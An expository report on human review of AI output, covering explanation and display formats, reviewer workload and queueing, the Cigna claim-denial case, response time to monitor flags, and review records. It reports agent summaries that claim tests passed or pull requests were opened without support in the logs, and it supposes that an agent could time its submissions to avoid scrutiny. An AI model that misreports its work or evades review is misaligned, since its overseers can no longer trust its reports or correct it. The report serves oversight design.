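The answer will also depend on the type of fault. In the refund example, more time would help the engineer find the problem with partial refunds but wouldn't settle the claim about the payment provider, which needs a test. For the abstract decisions that worry Pistillo and colleagues, such as which line of research to pursue, the experiment may be impossible, because nobody may know in advance which proposals are faulty.

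## Which information and format help reviewers find errors

Giving reviewers everything that might be relevant doesn't reliably help them find errors, and some of the extra material makes them more willing to accept a wrong answer.

A test of a format has to count both the faulty outputs that reviewers accept and the sound outputs that they reject. Asking reviewers whether the format helped isn't enough, because a format can make them more confident without making them better at finding errors.

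### Why explanations can make review worse

Many early studies seemed to show that people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have improved their scores.

They recruited 1,626 online participants for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

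On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer got 88%. Adding explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. This pattern did not appear on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

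An explanation can have both effects because it is usually an argument for the answer, and an AI can argue for a wrong answer too. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers got ChatGPT to argue for wrong answers simply by asking it why they were correct. Such an argument gives a reader who might otherwise have doubted the answer a plausible reason to accept it.

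In that experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The AI's answer appeared alone or with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
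| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The rejection rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help. The differences between the rows are more informative.

Overall accuracy can improve even when reviewers catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose people behaved in the same way with an AI that gave 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Adding explanations would reduce their mistaken decisions from about 373 to 279, because they would reject 99 fewer right answers. But they would also accept 83 of the wrong answers instead of 78. A company that measured only overall accuracy would consider the explanations a success. With links alone, people would accept only 68 wrong answers but make 308 mistakes in total. Which format is better depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

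### Evidence that is easier to check than the answer

Some explanations help reviewers find errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. Highlighting the words behind an AI's verdict on a beer review shows how the AI reached the verdict, but not whether the verdict is right. If the question is whether a maze has a way out, the AI can show a route, and anyone can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall.

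Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The difference is large, though Fok and Weld presumably knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

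In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five maze studies with 731 people. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of finding it themselves and the risk of accepting it unchecked. An explanation should therefore help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

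In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the way out takes much longer, highlighting the route led people to accept fewer wrong exits. Showing the same route as a written list ("left, left, up") removed this benefit because the list took too much work to follow.

People accepted the fewest wrong exits when the highlighted route stopped or changed color where it went through a wall. Only 31 people saw those versions, which have limited practical use because software that can detect the wall can also reject the route. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they were paid more for correct answers, so even good evidence may not help a reviewer who has little reason to check it.

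In the refund example, a paragraph explaining why the payment provider will ignore a repeated key is like the highlighted words in a beer review. A test that sends the provider the same refund twice is more like the highlighted route, because the engineer can see what the test sent and how the provider responded.

### Source links, confidence scores and highlighting

A source link makes an answer easier to check, but only if the reviewer opens it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a link, 24.2% when they left the links unopened, and 19.5% when there were no links. Those who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the links probably don't account for the whole difference. The links in the study led to real and mostly accurate web pages, and broken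 or irrelevant links would presumably help less.

Links also raised people's average confidence when the AI was wrong. Without an explanation, it rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. So a link can reassure people even if they don't open it. Quoting the relevant passage beside each claim should help, since the reviewer wouldn't need to open and search a page, but the experiment didn't test this.

Reviewers can miss an error even when the AI's explanation contains the evidence against it. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent explanations. They still accepted about 70%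 of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations.

Confidence scores are useful if they direct attention to the likely errors. In each set of 50 reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the AI got eight wrong, seven of them among the 25 reviews where it was less confident. A reviewer with time to check only half the cases would therefore have done better to check those 25. But the researchers had first corrected the scores, because the model's raw confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Also, no participant saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement from 82% to 89% came from the score.

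In one experiment, people saw the case for two answers when the AI was unsure and for one answer when it was confident. This made them less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. Reviewers can use a warning to decide where to look, but they still have to work out the right answer.

Highlighting has the same limit. The experiments above highlighted the words that influenced an answer or the route that supported it. None marked the passages a language model was least certain about, so they provide no direct evidence for that popular idea. Such marks could help a reviewer find a doubtful dose in a long clinical note, but they would miss errors the model was confident about, and they could not show that a symptom was left out because there would be no text to mark.

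### Agents' summaries and full logs

An agent's work is harder to check than a single answer because the mistake may be in any one of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people had a typical display with summaries, screenshots and a description of every step. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

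The second study tried three shorter displays:

- With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people caught 9 of 23 wrong answers (39%).
- With a short account linked to screenshots, they caught 12 of 23 (52%).
- With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, they caught 15 of 23 (65%).

Each display was used with a different set of tasks, and only two tasks in each set had a wrong answer, so the ranking may reflect the tasks rather than the displays. The flowchart may also have done poorly because it makes the agent's process clear but can hide a mistake within a step. People who missed an error often explained that the process had seemed reasonable.

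The third study compared a display that combined the checklist and the full log with the ordinary display. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the combined display and 271 with the ordinary one. But the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, because they rejected two fewer right answers with the combined display.

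The new design also made people more confident when they missed an error. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary display. The checklist may have contributed, because it put a green check mark beside any requirement marked as met in the agent's log, even if the log was wrong. A review packet that takes its verification status from the agent could have the same effect.

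Many developers skip the log and rely on the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared summaries with logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

A summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. Unsupported claims are more worrying than such omissions. One summary stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported a new pull request, but the log contains no command to create one. The study can't provide a reliable rate for such claims, because the AI model that judged many of them often disagreed with a human checker and was too lenient toward the agent.

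Reviewers can't rely on the summary to tell whether a session went badly. Summaries were only slightly less complete in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. This last comparison used broad categories such as reading, writing and running commands, so it shows a general tendency but can't identify particular false statements.

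None of this shows that people catch more errors with the full log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people felt overwhelmed by it. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes another interface for reading agent logs, but its test with eight people measured how quickly and accurately they could find information, not whether they noticed mistakes.

A sensible compromise is a short summary in which each claim links to the log entry that supports it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about results, such as "all tests pass", when the log contains no action that could have verified them. Software could have caught the false claim about tests this way before a reviewer read it.

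### Checking what will actually take effect

A reviewer may also check one output when the next step uses another. *Spatial Action Review* describes an AI model that answered questions about electron microscope images and separately marked the positions of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. A scientist would read the answer, but the next program would use the marks. In 54.4% of the cases with a correct answer, the marks covered fewer than half of the mitochondria. Good marks were only 5.8 percentage points more common when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

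This was an audit of the model's outputs, so it doesn't show whether scientists would have missed the bad marks. But it shows that they couldn't have inferred the quality of the marks from the answer, so the packet should show the marks on the image. Similarly, a person who approves a refund should see the payment instruction as well as the message to the customer.

For code, reviewers usually see a diff, which shows the lines that have changed. This saves them from rereading the rest and makes an unexpected deletion easy to spot. But a diff leaves out code that should have changed and didn't. The refund fix changes three files, so if the code for partial refunds is in a fourth, the engineer won't see it unless they look for it. None of the experiments described here compared diffs with complete new versions, so the support for using diffs comes from reasoning and long practice.

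In 2006, Jason Cohen of SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, published an analysis of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes, and Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the analysis doesn't establish that reviewers missed a larger share of them in larger changes.

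Splitting a change can also hide a fault. Suppose the agent submits the refund fix in two parts, one that builds the key and one that sends it to the provider. The first looks harmless because nothing uses the key yet, and a reviewer who sees only the second may not know that two partial refunds will have the same key. Small changes are easier to read, but the reviewer still needs to see how they fit together.

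### Drafts that are ready to send

In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues found that doctors missed most of the serious errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, although such drafts are short and a doctor should have the expertise to judge them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describe the results.

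Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area took part in a simulation. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

| Error in the draft | Doctors who corrected it |
|---|---|
| It treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug | 5 of 20 |
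| It overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot | At most 7 of 20 |
| It gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | At most 7 of 20 |
| It misspelled the name of a medication | At most 7 of 20 |

On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, so the last three figures must all have been close to seven. Detection therefore varied little, even though a missing warning, unlike a misspelled name, isn't visible in the draft.

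Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that the doctor checked the medical content. Despite the missed errors, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

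All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the child's condition without one. No real patient was at risk, which may have made them less careful. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, and a lower rate in practice could make doctors even less alert.

Part of the problem may be that a finished reply changes the doctor's task. A doctor writing from scratch first has to decide what might be wrong with the child. A doctor given a finished reply can easily skip that decision and check only whether the text reads well. The doctor can also send the reply with one click, but has to write a new one if they reject it.

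A finished answer can have a similar effect in other formats. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings was much lower:

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
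|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the mammogram every time, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones.

In real clinics, doctors seem less willing to use drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that adoption was low in live trials and that nearly all drafts needed editing. Staff at the New York health system also left most drafts unused. They may discard drafts that are obviously unsuitable and keep those that look right, including some with errors that are hard to see, so low use doesn't prove careful checking. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026),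 researchers who studied 146,000 portal conversations concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves.

For messages that describe new symptoms, a clinic could have the AI list the symptoms beside the relevant parts of the patient's record and leave the reply blank until the doctor has decided what to do. The doctor would judge the case before seeing a reply, but would get less help with writing. None of these studies tested this approach. The doctor would also need to see the original message, because the AI could still leave a symptom off the list.

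### The format choices compared

The ratings in the last column refer to evidence that a choice changes how many errors reviewers catch.

| Format choice | What it is meant to do | What researchers measured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the answer | Help reviewers judge whether to trust it | Rejection of wrong answers fell from 21.8% to 17.2% without source links. Bansal and colleagues found no overall gain over a confidence score. | Fairly strong that explanations alone often don't help; mostly online participants |
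| Evidence that is easy to check | Make checking cheaper than redoing the work | Highlighted routes reduced wrong acceptances in hard mazes, while written directions did not. | Good for mazes; weaker for professional work |
| Source links | Let reviewers compare claims with the original | Rejection of wrong answers rose from 21.8% to 31.8% without an explanation, though 189 of 308 people never opened a link. | Moderate; one large experiment on factual questions |
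| Confidence score | Direct attention to likely errors | People with the AI's answer and score did better than people alone, but no group saw the answer without the score. | Weak for the score itself |
| Highlighting uncertain passages | Show where a long text may be wrong | These experiments did not test it. | None here |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | Show what the agent took for granted | People caught 15 of 23 errors, compared with 9 of 23 for a flowchart. A later version caught no more than the ordinary display. | Weak; 12 people per study |
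| Agent's summary instead of the full log | Save reading time | Summaries mentioned about one action in eleven, and some claims had no support in the log. | Good on what summaries omit; none on detection |
| Diff against the original | Limit reading to what changed | These experiments did not compare it with a complete new version. | None here |
| Small batches of code | Keep each review manageable | Reviewers at Cisco found more defects per line in smaller changes. | Weak; old and observational |
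| Ready-to-send draft | Save writing time | Doctors missed two thirds of faulty drafts on average, and 35% to 45% sent each one unedited. | Good that errors get through; weak on how much the format is to blame |

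## How much time a review needs, and what happens when it runs out

The refund specification gives a payments engineer 30 minutes for each review and four working hours to answer. To know whether reviewers can meet limits like these, a team has to measure how long a proper review takes, multiply that by the number of outputs that arrive, and compare the total with the hours its reviewers actually have.

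### Setting review time from measured work

Suppose agents send 40 items a day and a careful review takes 12 minutes on average, for a total of 480 minutes of work. If the only qualified reviewer has 360 minutes a day after meetings and other duties, they can finish 30 reviews. The other ten wait until the next day, when 40 more arrive. After 20 working days the backlog is 200 items, and a new item waits nearly seven working days. Without help, the reviewer can check everything and avoid the backlog only by cutting the average review to nine minutes.

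Whether a reviewer with limited time should shorten reviews or skip some items depends on how quickly faults show up. If the chance of catching a fault rises in proportion to the time spent, 40 nine-minute reviews catch as many faults as 30 twelve-minute ones. If the reviewer spends the first four minutes of every review reading the task, the 30 longer reviews leave 240 minutes a day for finding faults and the 40 shorter ones leave only 200. It would then be better to do the 30 longer reviews and skip the ten items least likely to be wrong. If most faults are obvious early on, the shorter reviews catch more. To know which case applies, a team has to record when its reviewers find faults.

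The 12-minute estimate also needs a source. Past logs are the easiest one, but they show how long reviews took under the existing workload. If a long queue has already rushed reviewers into spending nine minutes per item, the logs will show nine minutes. It is safer to time several qualified people reviewing a sample of real items with no deadline. The spread of review times matters as well as the average. Three six-minute reviews and one 30-minute review average 12 minutes, but a 15-minute limit would cut short the review that needed the most time.

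Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, points out in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that finding an error starts another round of correction and rechecking. If a quarter of the items need a second review of eight minutes, the average review time per item rises from 12 minutes to 14, and the reviewer can take on only about 25 new items a day.

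Capacity also depends on who is reviewing. In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang (2026) warn that if expert reviewers resign, more junior colleagues may replace them, trust the AI more and sign off faster. A manager who tracks only reviews per hour would mistake the faster sign-offs for an improvement.

### Why waits grow before reviewers reach their limit

A queue forms even when a reviewer who can finish 30 items a day receives an average of 24, because items arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. If six items arrive together in the afternoon, the reviewer can't use idle time from the morning to review them.

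The simplest queue model has one reviewer, who takes items in order. The items arrive at random, and most reviews are short but a few are long. Let s be the average review time and ρ the load, meaning the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

s / (1 − ρ)

With 12-minute reviews, this gives:

| Load | Items a day | Average time to finish | Share that take over four hours |
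|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 24 minutes | Almost none |
| 80% | 24 | 60 minutes | 2% |
| 90% | 27 | 120 minutes | 14% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 240 minutes | 37% |

The times count only the hours set aside for review, so 240 minutes is two thirds of this reviewer's day. Going from 24 to 28.5 items a day adds 19% to the workload but makes the average item take four times as long to finish. At 100% of capacity, the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

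Real queues will differ from the model. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, the average time at 80% load would be 36 minutes instead of 60. If review times varied as the model assumes, two reviewers sharing one queue, each at 80% load, would cut the average from 60 minutes to about 33, provided both were qualified to review everything in it.

Spare time also determines how quickly a team recovers from a surge. At 80% load, the reviewer can handle six extra items a day, so a surge of 60 takes ten working days to clear. At 95% load, it takes 40 working days. A team that plans for full use of its reviewers' time will therefore miss many of its deadlines and take weeks to recover from a single surge.

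### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a mid-sized software company where reviewers became overloaded. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

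The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Even that understates the extra work, because the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
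| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that reviewers commented on in writing rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers grew. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person's capacity for thorough review seems to have stayed fairly fixed as pull requests increased. However, a reviewer may read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, and an automated reviewer may already have raised the points a person would have made.

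The waits also fit the queue model. He and colleagues measured the time from a pull request's first saved change to its final decision. The threshold for the slowest tenth rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a commented human review, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall threshold fell because fewer changes went through careful human review, but those that did were still slow.

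The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If weaker review had let many more serious faults through, developers should have had to undo more changes. But developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem and chooses to fix it that way, so He and colleagues can't rule out hidden defects, more incidents or code that is becoming harder to maintain.

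He and colleagues estimated AI's causal effect only on output. They compared each developer before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose use hadn't changed, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times at the usage levels of April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The evidence on review is weaker because automated review reached the whole company at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Human review thinned as volume grew, but the study doesn't show how much of the thinning AI caused. The study also covered only one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools.

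He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. At this company, the output target didn't capture the change in review because a pull request counted the same whether or not anyone had read it.

### Reviewers who don't know when to stop

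A writer usually knows when a report is finished. Feigh argues that checking has no such endpoint, because the checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take. A reviewer who has found nothing after five minutes has no clear reason to stop or to continue, so a long queue can easily lead them to stop.

Reviewers are more likely to stop searching early when faults are rare. Feigh compares the problem to airport screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewers of a fairly accurate AI system are also looking for something rare.

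A written stopping rule prevents "I found nothing" from meaning either a full check or a quick glance. The payments engineer could finish after looking at the evidence for every claim in the packet and spending five minutes considering what the packet leaves out. If time runs out first, the engineer can record which claims they didn't reach so a colleague can continue from there. Five minutes still won't be enough for a difficult case.

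Few experiments have tested how time pressure affects the review of AI output. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the consequences worse, because the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in frequency.

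In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed how people used the help and which kinds benefited them most. A format that works well in an unhurried test may therefore be wrong for a reviewer with a queue. Both of the paper's experiments used short tasks, so neither shows how long someone needs to find a fault in a long piece of agent work.

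### Three hundred thousand denials at 1.2 seconds each

Sometimes reviewers spend so little time on each case that they can't have really reviewed it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. A system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial.

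According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

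PXDX is more than a decade old and, as ProPublica describes it, works from a fixed list, so it isn't AI in the current sense. But the handoff has the same structure, in which software produces a result and a doctor's signature makes it official. The signature is needed because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months took 100 hours of doctors' time. At one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours, enough to occupy about 20 doctors for six hours a day. At 12 minutes each, Cigna would have needed about 240 doctors. A former executive who helped design PXDX told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

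Cigna saved money by making claims cheaper to deny. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million.

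Patients had to find the mistakes themselves, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after receiving a bill for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

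Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was designed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after patients had received care, so they affected only who paid.

ProPublica reported that a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, joining several state and federal regulators who were already examining the practice. Patients sued that July. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge found that Cigna's position contradicted the plain language of the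 plans because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't provide oversight at all.

The word "allegedly" matters because at that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true. Courthouse News explained that such a ruling doesn't decide the merits of a claim. The judge also found that PXDX had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. In its answer to the complaint (2025), Cigna denies that PXDX is an "algorithm", and in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) it maintains that medical directors reviewed the mismatched claims before signing off. In January 2026, *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed the case among those still ahead.

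### From review time to time to action

Review time is the time a person spends working on a case. Time to action runs from the AI system's act to a person's effective response. It includes review time as well as detection, waiting and any steps required after the reviewer reaches a conclusion, so a team with fast reviewers can still respond slowly.

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts and use OpenAI's account of one incident as an example:

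| Part of the delay | Time in the OpenAI incident |
|---|---|
| From the agent's behavior to the monitor's flag | Within 15 minutes |
| From the flag to the start of human review | 3 minutes |
| From the start of review to the end of the agent's run | 2.5 hours |

The response took up to two hours and 48 minutes, and almost 90% of that time came after a person had started the review. A faster monitor and more reviewers on duty could have saved 18 minutes at most. The timeline doesn't show how much of the remaining 2.5 hours went on reading, consulting colleagues or finding someone with the authority to end the run, and each would need a different remedy. A clearer packet would shorten the reading, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who isn't allowed to stop the agent.

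One solution is to let the first reviewer pause an agent before fully understanding the case. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public information that companies expect reviewers to dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes, though some reviews take much longer. Software could also pause the agent as soon as the monitor flags it. In the earlier example with 1,090 flags, most of them false, pausing each session for a 12-minute review would delay agents by a total of 218 hours. If the reviewers were at 80% load, each pause would last about an hour, making the total delay five times as long. The delay may still be worthwhile if the agent would otherwise continue to do damage, but a pause can also cause harm if the agent is halfway through moving a database.

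Anthropic reports that people almost always review the transcripts selected for them within a week. That is soon enough to find a recurring problem and change the next model's training, but not to stop an agent while it is running.

Pistillo and colleagues also consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 reviews a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. That rate is the number people at Anthropic read each week, and nobody has published a measurement of how many they could read. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

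Total review time depends heavily on the time each transcript takes. At 12 minutes each, 5,000 transcripts would take 1,000 hours, so ten people each reviewing for 30 hours a week would finish in a little over three weeks. At two hours each, which is plausible for a long agent run, they would need about 33 weeks. A company that timed its reviews could calculate an estimate like these instead of saying "years".

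Stopping the damage may require far fewer reviews than clearing the backlog. If the 5,000 flags come from one group of agents, a reviewer might see enough in the first ten to shut down the whole group. The remaining flags would still help show what the agents had done, but the agents would no longer be adding to them. A surge is more dangerous when many unrelated flags hide the few that need an immediate response.

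### When nobody answers in time

When a review times out, the software applies the default. There are four basic choices:

| Default | Where it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing gets worse while the case is pending | Other work stops behind it, or everyone forgets the case |
| Reject | Starting again is cheap and a wrong approval is costly | Someone loses a payment or service although nobody has judged the case |
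| Approve | Errors are cheap and reversible, and people check a sample later | The busier the reviewers are, the more goes through unseen |
| Reassign | Another qualified person has time | If everyone is overloaded, the case only moves between queues |

Apache Airflow is an open-source program that schedules and runs data-processing jobs. Its *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators* describes an optional feature that lets a person approve an AI agent's output, reject it or ask for changes. If the team has set a time limit and it expires, the job fails with an error. If there is no limit, the job waits until someone decides.

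The time limit covers all rounds of revision together. In the documentation's example, the reviewer has 30 minutes and can see up to five versions, an average of six minutes per version, including the time the agent takes to rewrite. The limit runs on clock time, so a job that produces its output at six in the evening will fail before anyone arrives the next morning. A job awaiting review also takes up one of the limited places for running jobs, so enough unanswered reviews can delay unrelated work. None of these settings approves the output automatically or passes it to a second reviewer, so a team that wants reassignment would have to build it separately.

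With the earlier figures of a 2% chance of error, a $5,000 loss from a wrong output and $200 of repeated work from rejecting a sound one, automatically approving an unreviewed item costs $100 on average, and automatically rejecting it costs $196. Approval is therefore the cheaper default until the loss from a wrong output reaches about $9,800. But the comparison has to include other people's costs. A wrongly denied vitamin D test cost the patient $350 and cost Cigna nothing unless the patient appealed.

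Automatic approval also removes review when reviewers are busiest. In the queue model, 2% of items exceed a four-hour limit at 80% load, and 37% do at 95%. The 37% figure would be lower in practice, because expired items leave the queue and shorten it, but a substantial share would still take effect without review. An employee could try to avoid scrutiny by submitting a change late on a Friday, and an agent could learn to do something similar if its training rewards finished tasks.

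The default can be a temporary step that limits the harm from delay without settling the whole case or approving the AI's output. The refund specification lets the engineer on call switch off automatic retries while the packet waits. For a prescription renewal, the equivalent might be a few days' supply of the medicine, which pharmacists in many American states can provide in an emergency.

A team can also reduce timeouts by limiting the queue. With 12-minute reviews and a four-hour limit, one reviewer can finish about 20 items before the last expires. When 20 are waiting, the software can stop agents from submitting more and give them other work. The agents then produce no more than people can review. A company that finds this too slow has to add reviewers or decide openly which outputs nobody will check.

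## What documentation shows about a review

A doctor signed each of Cigna's 300,000 quick denials, so on paper a doctor had decided every claim. Outsiders could not tell from the signatures how carefully the doctors had reviewed the claims. The average review time of 1.2 seconds per case came from other internal documents.

The case gives some support to both sides of a dispute over documentation. One side holds that records make reviewers accountable, because people take more care when their names stay attached to a decision, and auditors can later identify those who were careless. The other side thinks organizations mostly end up with paperwork for decisions nobody examined, and that the paperwork makes those decisions harder to challenge.

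A study published in 2000 supports the first view. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than the others. But these students expected someone to question them, so the result favors records only where someone checks them.

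### What a useful record contains

Suppose the payments engineer sends back the refund fix because two partial refunds on one order would share a key. The agent submits a second version, and the engineer approves it. A useful record of that approval has seven items:

| Item | Entry for the refund fix | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Output and system version | Version 2 of the change; the agent's model and its instructions | Whether the code now running is the code the engineer approved |
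| What the screen displayed | The packet, with "not tested" beside the claim about the real payment provider | Whether the reviewer could have seen the fault |
| Who decided | A named payments engineer | Whether that person had the training and authority, and had no part in the work |
| When the review opened and closed | 10:04 to 10:31 | Whether the time was long enough, and whether the same person had other reviews open |
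| Decision | Approve, but hold the release until the provider test passes | Whether the software obeyed |
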